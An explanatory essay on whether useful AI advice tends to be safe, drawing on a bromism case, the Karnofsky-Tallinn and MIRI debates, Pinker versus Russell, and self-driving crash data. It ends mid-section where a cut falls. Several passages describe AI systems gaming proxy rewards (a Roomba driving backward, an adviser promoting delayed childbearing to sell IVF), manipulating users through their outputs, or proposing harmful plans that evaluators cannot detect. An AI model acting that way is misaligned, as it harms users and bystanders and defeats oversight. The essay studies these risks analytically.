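# Are useful AI suggestions also safe ones? How the link holds or breaks as capability grows

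## What makes an AI's suggestion useful, and what makes it safe

People now get advice from AI systems on subjects from diet to tax to computer code. They want it to be useful, meaning that it gets them what they asked for, and safe, meaning that it doesn't hurt them or anyone else. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether useful advice also tends to be safe. Optimists argue that a system able to work out which actions would help someone has most of what it needs to tell which ones are safe, much as a car that drives well also avoids obstacles. Critics answer that competence is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it, and that this difference starts to matter once systems become powerful.

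Someone who wants to eat less chloride might ask a chatbot what to use instead of table salt, which is sodium chloride. The chatbot could suggest herbs, pepper and lemon juice, or it could suggest sodium bromide, a similar salt with bromide in place of chloride. Both suggestions would reduce the user's chloride intake, but sodium bromide poisons people who eat it for long enough.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report, describes a 60-year-old man who read about the harms of salt, consulted OpenAI's ChatGPT, bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate within a day of admission, and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the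 top of the normal range. It is less certain how much the chatbot contributed. The physicians never saw the man's conversation, and they think that what he read about swapping chloride for bromide was probably about another use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. That model is several generations old, so the case is weak evidence of how chatbots behave in 2026, but it makes the terms of the dispute easier to define.

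An AI system is an *adviser* when it proposes actions for a person or another program to carry out. A suggestion is *useful* if following it advances the user's stated goal. It is *safe* if following it does no serious harm to the user or to others, whether or not anyone thought to forbid that harm.

On these definitions the bromide answer counts as useful, even though the man cared about chloride only for the sake of his health. The definition is narrow because if "useful" meant serving everything a person cares about, no poisonous answer could be useful, and usefulness would imply safety by definition. Goals can also be harmful in themselves. The man wanted to cut out chloride altogether, and the physicians suspected that a shortage of it had upset his blood chemistry, so even the herbs and lemon juice stop being good advice if the user takes the goal far enough.

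The clause about harms that nobody thought to forbid matters because lists of forbidden advice are always incomplete. In the early 20th century, many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, and physicians believed it contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. American regulators removed it between 1975 and 1989, and awareness of the danger faded. A developer writing a list of dangerous suggestions today could easily leave it off. Banning every mention of bromide would also be wrong, because whether a suggestion is safe depends on who will follow it and for what purpose. Suggesting bromide to someone who wants a cleaning product may do no harm.

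Suggestions also need an *evaluator*, a person or program that scores them both while developers train an adviser and while people use it. Evaluators can rarely measure what people want directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for it. Suppose the evaluator is a short program that passes any proposed seasoning that isn't a chloride salt. It gives lemon juice and sodium bromide the same score, even though sodium bromide can make the user ill. A physician would score them very differently.

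*Capability* means how wide a range of actions a system can find and how well it predicts and achieves results. Range matters as much as prediction here. A chess program predicts very well, but it can only propose legal chess moves, which are harmless. An adviser that answers questions about chemistry and diet could suggest a poison.

### Ability, tendency and evidence

People who call an adviser safe may mean that it can predict harm, that it tends not to propose harmful actions, or that outsiders have good evidence that they can rely on that tendency. Any one of these can be true without the others.

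Asking the system what happens to a person who eats sodium bromide every day for three months would test whether it can identify the danger. The physicians don't describe asking this, so the cause of the bad answer remains unclear. The system may have lacked the information that bromide is harmful, or it may have had that information but not used it when asked about substitutes. It would have listed bromide without a warning in either case, but more knowledge would help only in the first.

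The tendency shows up in what a system proposes when nobody has mentioned harm. A single reply reveals little about it. The physicians note that ChatGPT's responses vary between conversations and build on what the user typed earlier. Measuring it takes many requests, including some where the harmful option is also the most effective.

The man had no evidence to go on. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI, when asked about the case, pointed to its terms, which state that its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition and that users should not rely on the output as a sole source. Terms like these make users responsible for checking the advice, but they don't show how often it does harm. Even if an adviser tends to give excellent advice, a careful person has reason to hold back when no outsider can confirm that it does.

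### Three claims that people run together

The hopeful view of advisers contains three claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for all.

- The *knowledge claim*: an AI able to find useful actions is also able, or nearly able, to tell which of them are harmful.
- The *aim claim*: an AI trained to propose useful actions will thereby tend to propose safe ones.
- The *trend claim*: the link between usefulness and safety holds or tightens as capability grows.

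The knowledge claim can be true while the aim claim is false. For example, a bank might use an AI adviser to choose which customers to offer a loan. The adviser forecasts repayment accurately, so it can identify the families a loan would ruin. But the bank trained it to maximize the number of offers that customers accept, and desperate people accept readily. Because this proxy gives no weight to the forecast of ruin, the adviser recommends offering those families the loan.

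Both claims can also hold today while the trend claim fails. For example, an AI tax adviser might work with the few dozen usual deductions. It can tell which would be fraudulent, and it proposes only the honest ones because the accountants who scored its answers in training marked down the rest. A far more capable successor finds thousands of schemes that no accountant has seen, and a few of them lower the client's bill by emptying someone else's pension fund several transactions away. Accountants who can't follow a scheme that far see only the lower bill and give it high marks. The successor's suggestions are more useful and less safe, even though the older system's record was honest and accurate.

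The philosopher Nick Bostrom summarized this worry in a line that the investor Jaan Tallinn quoted in 2011 in his exchange with the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky: "When dumb, smarter is safer… however, when smart, smarter is more dangerous." The line is a slogan without a supporting argument, but it raises the possibility that AI systems could become safer for years as they get smarter, and then become more dangerous. If so, a good safety record from weaker systems would be poor evidence about stronger ones.

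The trend claim is also ambiguous, because a model can be better aligned than earlier ones and still pose more risk. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote, in a passage reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, that Claude Mythos Preview was by a wide margin its best-aligned release on almost every dimension it could measure, but also probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any release so far. Anthropic compared the model to a careful, seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says more simply that more capable models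 can do more harm if they fail.

Some invented numbers show how both statements can be true. Say an older adviser makes one harmful suggestion in 1,000 and each does $1,000 of damage, while a newer one makes one in 10,000 and each does $100,000. The expected damage per suggestion is

- older adviser: 1/1,000 × $1,000 = $1
- newer adviser: 1/10,000 × $100,000 = $10

The newer adviser errs a tenth as often but does ten times as much damage in total. Anyone who says that safety improves with capability therefore has to specify whether they mean the share of suggestions that do harm or the total harm done. The Mythos case, however, is only indirect evidence about advisers. It rests on Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and Anthropic stresses in its risk report that people use the model more autonomously than any earlier one, so part of the risk comes from actions that no human carries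 out or approves.

### How developers train a language model

Most current advisers are language models, which developers train in two broad stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. As Burden describes, this gives it a general grasp of language that developers can adapt to particular uses. Human or automatic evaluators then score the model's answers, and developers use those scores as rewards to make the kinds of answer evaluators prefer more likely.

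A model learns to predict text about poisons, debts and accidents, which is one reason to find the knowledge claim plausible. The aim claim depends much more on the rewards, which reflect harm only as far as the evaluator notices and penalizes it.

### Where the dispute began

People first debated these questions at length because a charity was seeking donations. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to build safe advanced AI, and later to work on the dangers such an AI would bring. Much of its thinking concerned "Friendly AI", meaning AI that on the whole acts for humanity's benefit. Karnofsky worked at GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and people kept asking him about the institute.

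Karnofsky was interested but unconvinced. A post on GiveWell's blog described the risks and upsides of AI as enormous and said it was regrettable that many people laugh the subject off, but it did not rate the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. In a February 2011 interview (Open Philanthropy, 2011), Karnofsky told the institute that the people who ought to know better mostly ignored its arguments or disagreed with them. The institute replied that its two biggest endorsers were probably Peter Thiel and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

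Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, with Dario Amodei also on the call, and then exchanged emails until 24 June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) contains the emails and an edited paraphrase of the call. Tallinn put the probability that humanity would die in a disaster caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine at or above human level across intellectual tasks) "in double digits". Karnofsky thought AGI would most likely arrive as an adviser that reports its conclusions and leaves people to act, and he sketched a short program to illustrate this. Both men accepted that an adviser this powerful would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, but they disagreed about what would happen when the user meant well.

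If Karnofsky was right, well-meaning people could use a powerful adviser safely and even have it do the research on Friendly AI, so the institute's own work would serve little purpose. Tallinn's view implied that hardly anyone was working on a problem that might kill everyone.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, and judged that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than giving. One of his main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool", which displays its conclusions to a user, and an "agent", which acts on them. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, who had read a draft, conceded that the complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing. He put the one about tools in the unanswered group.

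The longest discussion took place on 27 October 2013. MIRI (2014) lists the five participants and their posts at the time: Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI; Muehlhauser, its executive director; Karnofsky, co-CEO of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky had called the meeting, and at the start of the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he admits that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. He wanted to know whether MIRI should be trying to build a Friendly AI itself, whether its technical problems were worth solving, and whether it was attracting the right people.

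MIRI edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript for clarity, brevity and privacy. Steinhardt drafted the separate summary of disagreements. Yudkowsky thought it expressed several of his views poorly and supplied his own wording for them, while Steinhardt kept his original statements for the other side. The conversation went well beyond MIRI's strategy, including whether anyone could build a pure question-answering machine and whether people could inspect its workings. For a few lines, Amodei and Yudkowsky directly discussed whether an AI that works is therefore more likely to be safe.

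## The argument that a useful adviser is nearly a safe one

Amodei's side of that exchange drew on an argument that its supporters usually gave in pieces. In full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To propose useful actions, a system has to predict what those actions will lead to.
2. Harms are among the things that actions lead to.
3. A suggestion that ruins something the user cares about is not useful to that user.
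4. So a program that ranks actions by usefulness needs only a small change to rank them by safety as well.

Premises 1 and 2 support the knowledge claim, since a system that forecasts the results of an action should forecast the bad results as well as the good. Premise 3 supports the aim claim because it makes harming the user a way of failing at the task. If the argument works, a developer who has built a powerful adviser has done most of the work of making it safe.

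### Karnofsky's program

Karnofsky came closest to writing the argument down as code. Tallinn had suggested that pretty much every AI system contains parts that push some quantity as high as it will go, and that this makes powerful systems hard to keep safe. On 18 May 2011 Karnofsky replied with a short program and asked which part of it worried him. He compared the program to Google Maps, which proposes a route but doesn't drive the car. In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, it works like this:

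- The first line turns the user's request into a *utility function*, a rule that scores any outcome by how well it matches what the user wants.
- The second line starts a loop that takes actions one at a time from a fixed list of everything the program could propose.
- The third line predicts the outcome of the action, using a fixed set of data too large for any person to process.
- The fourth line applies the utility function to the predicted outcome to get a score.
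- The fifth line compares this score with the highest so far. If the new score is higher, the program stores the action as the new leader.
- Once the loop ends, the last line reports the leading action. It splits the action into parts and displays forecasts for different times and under different assumptions.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step needed to do anything beyond the abilities of the humans and computers of the day.

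The sketch contains no safety term. The natural place for one is the fourth line, after the program has predicted the outcome and before it compares scores:

score = usefulness − weight × probability of serious harm

This is the "small change" in the argument's conclusion. It adds one subtraction, and the program already has the forecast it needs to estimate the harm. An optimist could even say that the program needs no change, because if the first line accurately describes what the user wants, an outcome in which the user gets poisoned will already score badly.

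Karnofsky left this job to the user, who could look at the forecasts, add a constraint and run the program again, as a driver can ask Google Maps for a different route. That works only if users can spot the harm in a plan, which gets harder as plans get more complicated.

### An invented example

Suppose a warehouse owner asks an adviser how to get rid of pests. The adviser scores three methods out of 100 for usefulness, based on how many pests each would kill. It also estimates the probability that each method would seriously harm someone. The numbers are made up.

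| Method | Usefulness | Probability of harm | Usefulness − 100 × probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps | 60 | 0.001 | 59.9 |
| Heating the building | 85 | 0.01 | 84 |
| Poison gas | 95 | 0.30 | 65 |

If the adviser ranks the methods by usefulness alone, it recommends the gas. If it first subtracts 100 times the probability of harm from each method's usefulness, it recommends heating the building, which kills nearly as many pests at a thirtieth of the risk. This example fits the argument, because a single subtraction is enough to replace a dangerous recommendation with a sensible one.

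But the subtraction relies on two numbers that the program has to get from somewhere. One is the weight of 100, which means that the owner would give up one point of usefulness to avoid one percentage point of risk. The adviser couldn't work out whether that is the right trade from any amount of knowledge about pests or gas. Somebody has to choose the weight, and the owner might choose a lower one than the people who work in the building would.

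In this example the adviser recommends heating at any weight from about 35 to about 2,800. Below that range it recommends the gas, and above it falls back on the traps. A developer could therefore be wrong about the weight by a factor of two in either direction without changing the recommendation. There would be less room for error if the options were closer in risk.

The other number is the probability of harm. The argument is stronger here, because a system that predicts outcomes well should be able to estimate that probability. But errors can still change its recommendation. With a weight of 100, the adviser recommends the gas whenever it estimates the risk at below 0.11. If it estimates 0.10 when the true risk is 0.30, it will recommend the gas, by 85 points to 84. Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as serious harm before the program can estimate how likely they are. Developers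 could instead train a separate model to estimate harm from examples, but that has its own difficulties.

A badly chosen harm term can fail even when the system does exactly what the score rewards. Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized front-bumper collisions. The Roomba learned to drive backward. The safety term was a small addition, but it counted only hits on the front bumper, while the programmer wanted to prevent any collision with the furniture.

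The pest example also shows that premise 3 is false if "useful" only means advancing the stated goal, since the gas kills the most pests. The premise requires "useful" to mean good for the user overall. But then someone has to build a score that reflects everything the user cares about, which is much more work than adding a subtraction.

Karnofsky assumes the bigger part of the job is done in his first line, which he described as a function that understands what the speaker wants about as well as a human would. No computer could do that in 2011, but language models now interpret everyday requests well, so this part of his sketch looks much more realistic than it did when he wrote it.

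### Does useful advice require prediction?

Premise 1 has exceptions, because a system can give useful advice without predicting anything, by repeating whatever worked before. In the 2013 discussion that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky worried about such systems. He imagined a process that makes random changes to a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions), runs each version in a simulation, and keeps the one that did best over the last thousand runs. The process doesn't have to represent why the policy works or what else it does.

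Steinhardt doubted that anyone could get far with a system that took past success at face value and never checked how robust its choices were. It might be unfriendly in some sense, he said, but "it just wouldn't function". Yudkowsky answered that human brains function, even though evolution kept them only because they had worked before, and that they go wrong in surroundings evolution never prepared them for, such as ones with high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt thought they don't go very wrong. In his view, the world changes constantly, so a system that can't cope with ordinary changes will break long before it becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.

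This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could cause disaster by outwitting everyone while understanding almost nothing. It is weaker as a defence of ordinary advisers, because a system can work well and still give some harmful advice, as ChatGPT did with its bromide answer. Developers quickly notice and fix errors that stop a system from doing its job, but an error that hurts a few users months later can remain for a long time.

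Amodei asked Yudkowsky about an AI that learns inside a virtual world, such as a game, and carries false assumptions from it into the real one. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound like an AI that could end the world. Amodei said that was his point, since many of the AI systems that could in principle end the world might make this kind of mistake first and so never threaten anyone. Yudkowsky agreed that something like this had been happening for sixty years, with AI systems understanding too little to be dangerous. Amodei then suggested that there may be some correlation between an AI being safe and it actually working. Yudkowsky accepted the correlation but held that an AI can work without being safe, even though it has to work to be safe.

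Amodei claimed only "some correlation", plausibly reasoning that careless design tends to produce systems that are both dangerous and useless. This correlation offers protection because the dangerous systems don't work. As developers get better at building systems that understand the world, fewer dangerous designs will fail early, and the correlation should weaken. His remark therefore gives little support to the trend claim.

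### What a forecast can leave out

Premise 2 is true of actions, which do have harmful consequences, but a system won't necessarily predict those consequences. An adviser that ranks pest treatments by the number of pests they kill has to predict how many pests will die, but it can ignore what a gas does to human lungs. Karnofsky's program avoids this problem because its third line predicts the whole outcome before the fourth line scores it. But a developer who wanted to save time and computing power would have the program predict only what the score depends on.

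How much the system has to know therefore depends on the task. It can suggest a chess move without forecasting human welfare, but to advise on diet or business it has to anticipate how people will react. Amodei made a similar point about another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that makes people happy by getting them to smile and later finds a way to cover the world with smiley faces instead. Amodei said that to get people to smile, the AI would need a detailed model of what makes them smile, which in that setting is what makes them happy. Steinhardt called the imagined AI "extraordinarily dysfunctional". Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between happiness and smiley faces perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood what it was aiming at.

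By the end of that exchange, nobody disputed that a powerful AI would know a great deal about people. This supports the knowledge claim for broad advisers but leaves the aim claim open.

### Could the prediction step itself do harm?

Tallinn answered Karnofsky's question by saying that the prediction function worried him. Under Premise 1, prediction happens before any action, so a program can examine a thousand dangerous plans without hurting anyone. Tallinn doubted that this would stay true of a very powerful system. In their phone call he had said that such a system might convert the whole planet into computing hardware to work out an answer or check it. He later proposed a test for anyone who thinks they have designed a safe question-answering machine. They should explain what guarantees that the computation would have no harmful side effects if someone asked the machine an extremely hard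 question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

Karnofsky didn't see where the danger would come from. He argued that to compare several actions, a computer must be able to estimate what each would do without performing it, as people often do when they imagine an action, such as a robbery, without carrying it out. The prediction step could be a large calculation that takes an action and some data as input and returns a forecast. Computers already run complex calculations on complex data without interfering in the world. Tallinn thought the name "predict" hid all the hard problems, because they had defined the program as a full AGI and most of its intelligence had to be in that one function.

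Karnofsky's answer holds for the program he wrote. Its data and list of actions are fixed, so nothing in the prediction step would lead it to collect more information or look for more hardware. But developers might not build it that way, because a system that can gather fresh data, run experiments or use more computers will often predict better than one that can't. Many current advisers search the web and run code while they work on an answer, so part of their prediction already consists of actions, even if most of these are harmless. Karnofsky's sketch is safe on this point because he made prediction passive, which Premise 1 doesn't require.

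Tallinn also listed manipulative answers among the possible side effects. Showing someone a forecast is an action, since it changes what they do next. Karnofsky's program scores each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, and leaves out the report's effect on its reader. In 2013 Amodei thought the danger lay in an AI that includes people's reactions to its own output in its plans, and he hoped that designers could keep those reactions out. Yudkowsky doubted that they could, partly because a system that reasons about the world will naturally reason about its users too.

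The two men ended up disagreeing widely. Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's view as a 99% or higher chance that the first AGI would resemble the Google Maps program, would have no side effects, and would never help anyone build a more dangerous kind of AGI. Tallinn himself put the chance below 10% just because so many things had to be true at once, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough for now, and that anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by splitting it into enough parts. Neither had data on how such a system would behave, so their estimates differed mostly because they expected developers to act differently.

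### Pinker's case that good judgement is part of intelligence

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, makes the boldest version of the argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He discusses stories in which an AI is given a single goal and causes a disaster by taking it literally, such as flooding a town to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting. They require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to hand it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire human brains but can't work out what people meant. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is not an add-on to intelligence" that engineers could forget to install, because it is intelligence. He says the same about the ability to interpret what a speaker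 intends.

If Pinker is right, the argument's conclusion doesn't need even the small change, because an adviser that recommends poison gas for a warehouse full of workers would be stupid.

Pinker defended this view against Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). He said that engineers design even a car to do more than get from A to B as fast as possible. They also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

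Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring. Researchers have studied decisions with several goals for more than 50 years, and Uber's software for getting someone to the airport already balances several. However many goals a system has, he argued, it still has to combine them into a single ranking of possible futures, and designers will leave out things that people value. They might include a thousand and miss a million others. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, because nobody is thinking of changing it, but plenty of people would object if it turned orange with pink stripes. A powerful system will tend to push whatever the list omits to extreme values if that helps with anything on the list.

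The warehouse adviser already has two goals, to kill pests and avoid hurting people. Suppose the owner also stores paintings there, and the heat ruins them. A third goal, to avoid damaging goods, would fix that, but another treatment could still harm something else. Russell agreed that each added goal reduces the risk. He still thought this was a broken way to design AI, because the designer has to think of each harm before the system finds a plan that causes it.

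Pinker replied that the frightening stories all involve a single goal, and that engineers would test any system thoroughly before giving it control. Russell answered that tests miss things, citing Intel, which tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the circuitry. He also recalled Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, telling him that only someone extremely stupid would put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximizing clicks, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing that years earlier because it was the wrong objective.

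Intelligence can't settle which goals a system should balance, as Pinker himself acknowledges. His essay states that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is different from wanting something. His explanation of why a clever machine wouldn't automatically want to dominate people depends on this point, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that such a machine would automatically care about them. In the conversation with Russell, he applied the point to software that selects among people and reproduces past inequities, saying that the problem is the goal its designers gave it rather than a lack of intelligence.

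His remark about interpreting a speaker's intentions is more promising, because it offers a way around incomplete lists. An adviser that understands people could infer that the owner wants the paintings to survive, even though nobody mentioned them. Russell proposes something partly similar, AI systems that treat human preferences as uncertain, though he warns that they could also go wrong by changing what people want. Both men therefore place some hope in machines that work out what people want instead of following a fixed list, which would help with the goals of the person asking.

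### Harm to people other than the user

Premise 3 covers only what the user cares about, but a safe suggestion must also avoid harming other people. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gave Prospect magazine an example of a suggestion that is useful but unsafe. Someone asks a machine to sell more IVF, and the machine learns to encourage people to delay having children, because some of them may then need IVF. The seller gets exactly what they asked for, but the plan harms people who waited too long and who never used the adviser. Rahwan added that a human would have to be very villainous to think of such a plan.

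Defenders of this argument usually say that most users care about other people, so a suggestion that hurts strangers also fails the user. That is often true, and it was part of Karnofsky's view. He expected his program to be safe with a well-intentioned user, particularly one willing to let others impose checks. But caring about strangers only helps if the user notices what happens to them or the score reflects it. A kind clinic manager might approve an advertising campaign about building a career before starting a family and never connect it with infertility ten years later.

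Pinker and Russell disagreed about a real case, the fossil fuel industry. Russell borrowed an idea from the inventor Danny Hillis, who compares a corporation to an algorithm that maximizes a badly designed objective, such as profit. On this view, the industry has outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker preferred the simpler explanation that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage to others. They differed on who was to blame, but on either explanation the industry became very good at giving customers what they wanted without becoming safe for everyone else.

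Developers can respond by including harm to others in the score, alongside harm to the user. Premise 3 gives them some help with harm to users, who complain about advice that hurts them, but strangers rarely get to rate the advice. The catalytic converter on Pinker's list similarly protects others, since it cleans exhaust that mostly other people breathe. Pinker's essay credits the great fall in accidental deaths during the 20th century to governments and engineers who used accident statistics to write regulations and change designs. Those statistics included victims who had never bought the product.

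## The car that avoids obstacles

Driving is the activity in which usefulness and safety look hardest to separate. A car has to avoid obstacles to reach its destination, so obstacle avoidance is part of driving well. To turn left across traffic, a self-driving car has to predict where the oncoming vehicles will be in a few seconds, and it uses the same prediction to make progress and to avoid a crash. Engineers who improve its cameras or its forecasts therefore make it both more useful and safer. The goal is also easy to state, because "get there quickly without hitting anyone" doesn't require a theory of human welfare.

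Supporters of the hopeful view can argue that advice is no different, since a plan that ends in disaster is no more useful to the user than a car that crashes is to its passenger.

The analogy supports the knowledge claim, at least for driving. Whether it also supports the aim claim depends on which route the car takes when the quickest one isn't the safest.

### Trading minutes against collisions

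The planner is the part of the software that decides where the car goes. One simple design counts a collision as a certain number of minutes and adds it to the travel time:

cost = travel time + weight × probability of collision

Suppose route A takes 8 minutes with a collision probability of 0.02, and route B takes 10 minutes with a probability of 0.0001. (No real road is as dangerous as A, but the arithmetic is easier this way.)

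| A collision counts as | Cost of route A | Cost of route B | Planner takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minutes | 8 + 20 = 28 | 10 + 0.1 = 10.1 | B |
| 50 minutes | 8 + 1 = 9 | 10 + 0.005 ≈ 10 | A |

The choice changes when a collision counts the same as about 100 minutes. Both rows use the same forecasts, so better prediction can't show which row is right.

A planner that minimizes only travel time still gives collisions some weight, because a crashed car doesn't arrive. But that weight is only the passenger's lost time, which can be small. If a typical collision on route A delays the passenger by an hour, A averages 9.2 minutes and B still averages about 10. The planner would take A, at 200 times the risk, even if the collision breaks a cyclist's leg. For it to choose B, somebody has to decide that it should also count harm to the cyclist.

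As with the pest treatments, either a wrong forecast or a wrong weight can produce a bad plan. Both seem to have contributed to one well-documented crash.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

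The first problem was bad prediction. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching several times. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her past positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

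By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly predicted a collision, but it did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, during which the car held off emergency braking while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, which would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. After the pause, the software could apply maximum braking only if that would still prevent the collision. It no longer would, so the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator was unhurt.

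Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't attribute those to needless braking, but a car that often brakes hard for nothing endangers whoever is behind it. The rule against braking hard just to soften a crash is harder to defend. The NTSB found that it increased the risk, and Uber dropped it afterwards.

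The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the operator's failure to watch the road. She had looked down towards her phone 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The crash is therefore not a clear example of software putting progress ahead of a life, but it does show that a correct forecast of harm, even a late one, makes no difference if the designers have programmed the system not to act on it.

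The Volvo also came from the factory with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own braking on. Assuming perfect sensors, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, so the system might have saved her life in Tempe. Volvo's system also undercuts the opening line of the analogy, because carmakers did add obstacle avoidance as an extra to cars that people could already drive.

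### A safety rule outside the planner

In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed that a car should never trade safety for speed. Under its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, the planner is free to look for a quick and comfortable way through traffic, but a separate set of formulas blocks any manoeuvre that would leave the car in a dangerous position.

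The best-known formula sets the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up for its whole reaction time and only then brakes, and not very hard:

minimum gap = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car, t the reaction time, a the acceleration during that time, and b and B the braking of the rear and front cars. Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), the reaction time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The minimum gap is then 15 + 1 + 36 − 14 = 38 metres.

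The planner can't shorten the gap, however late the passenger is. This is an advantage over a weighted sum, but people still have to decide how much caution is enough when they choose the numbers in the formula, just as they had to choose the weight on a collision. If they assume that the car behind will brake at 6 instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 26 metres. The rules also cover only the dangers that Mobileye wrote formulas for. They aim to keep the car from causing a crash, but it could still be in one it didn't cause.

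### Waymo's record

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In September 2026 Waymo reported on more than 270 million miles driven without a human at the wheel in five US metropolitan areas through the end of June. It counted 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the injury crash rates as 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

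These are Waymo's own numbers, and the human rate is partly an estimate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that Waymo applies a 32% correction to human injury crashes because people don't report all of them. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to measure fatal crashes separately.

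An outside study supports this. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of the US car insurers, published an analysis of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', according to Clubic.

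Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because the human fleet includes many old cars without it. Insurance data suggest that this explains little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population and 90% fewer than for the newest cars with modern driver assistance.

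For cars, the trend claim looks good so far. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an early study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. The figure was about the same once Waymo had driven nearly 40 times as far, although the methods behind it changed in between. But the range of things a Waymo car can do has hardly grown. It still only steers, accelerates and brakes, and Waymo compares its crash rates with human ones only on surface streets. The record also provides little evidence about the aim claim. Waymo puts its software through a formal safety review before using it on public roads, so the low crash rate shows what a company can achieve when it works hard on both good driving and safety, but not that good driving would have brought safety without that extra work.

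### The school buses

In late 2025 some Waymo cars began driving past stopped school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while a school bus shows its stop signals. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains what went wrong.

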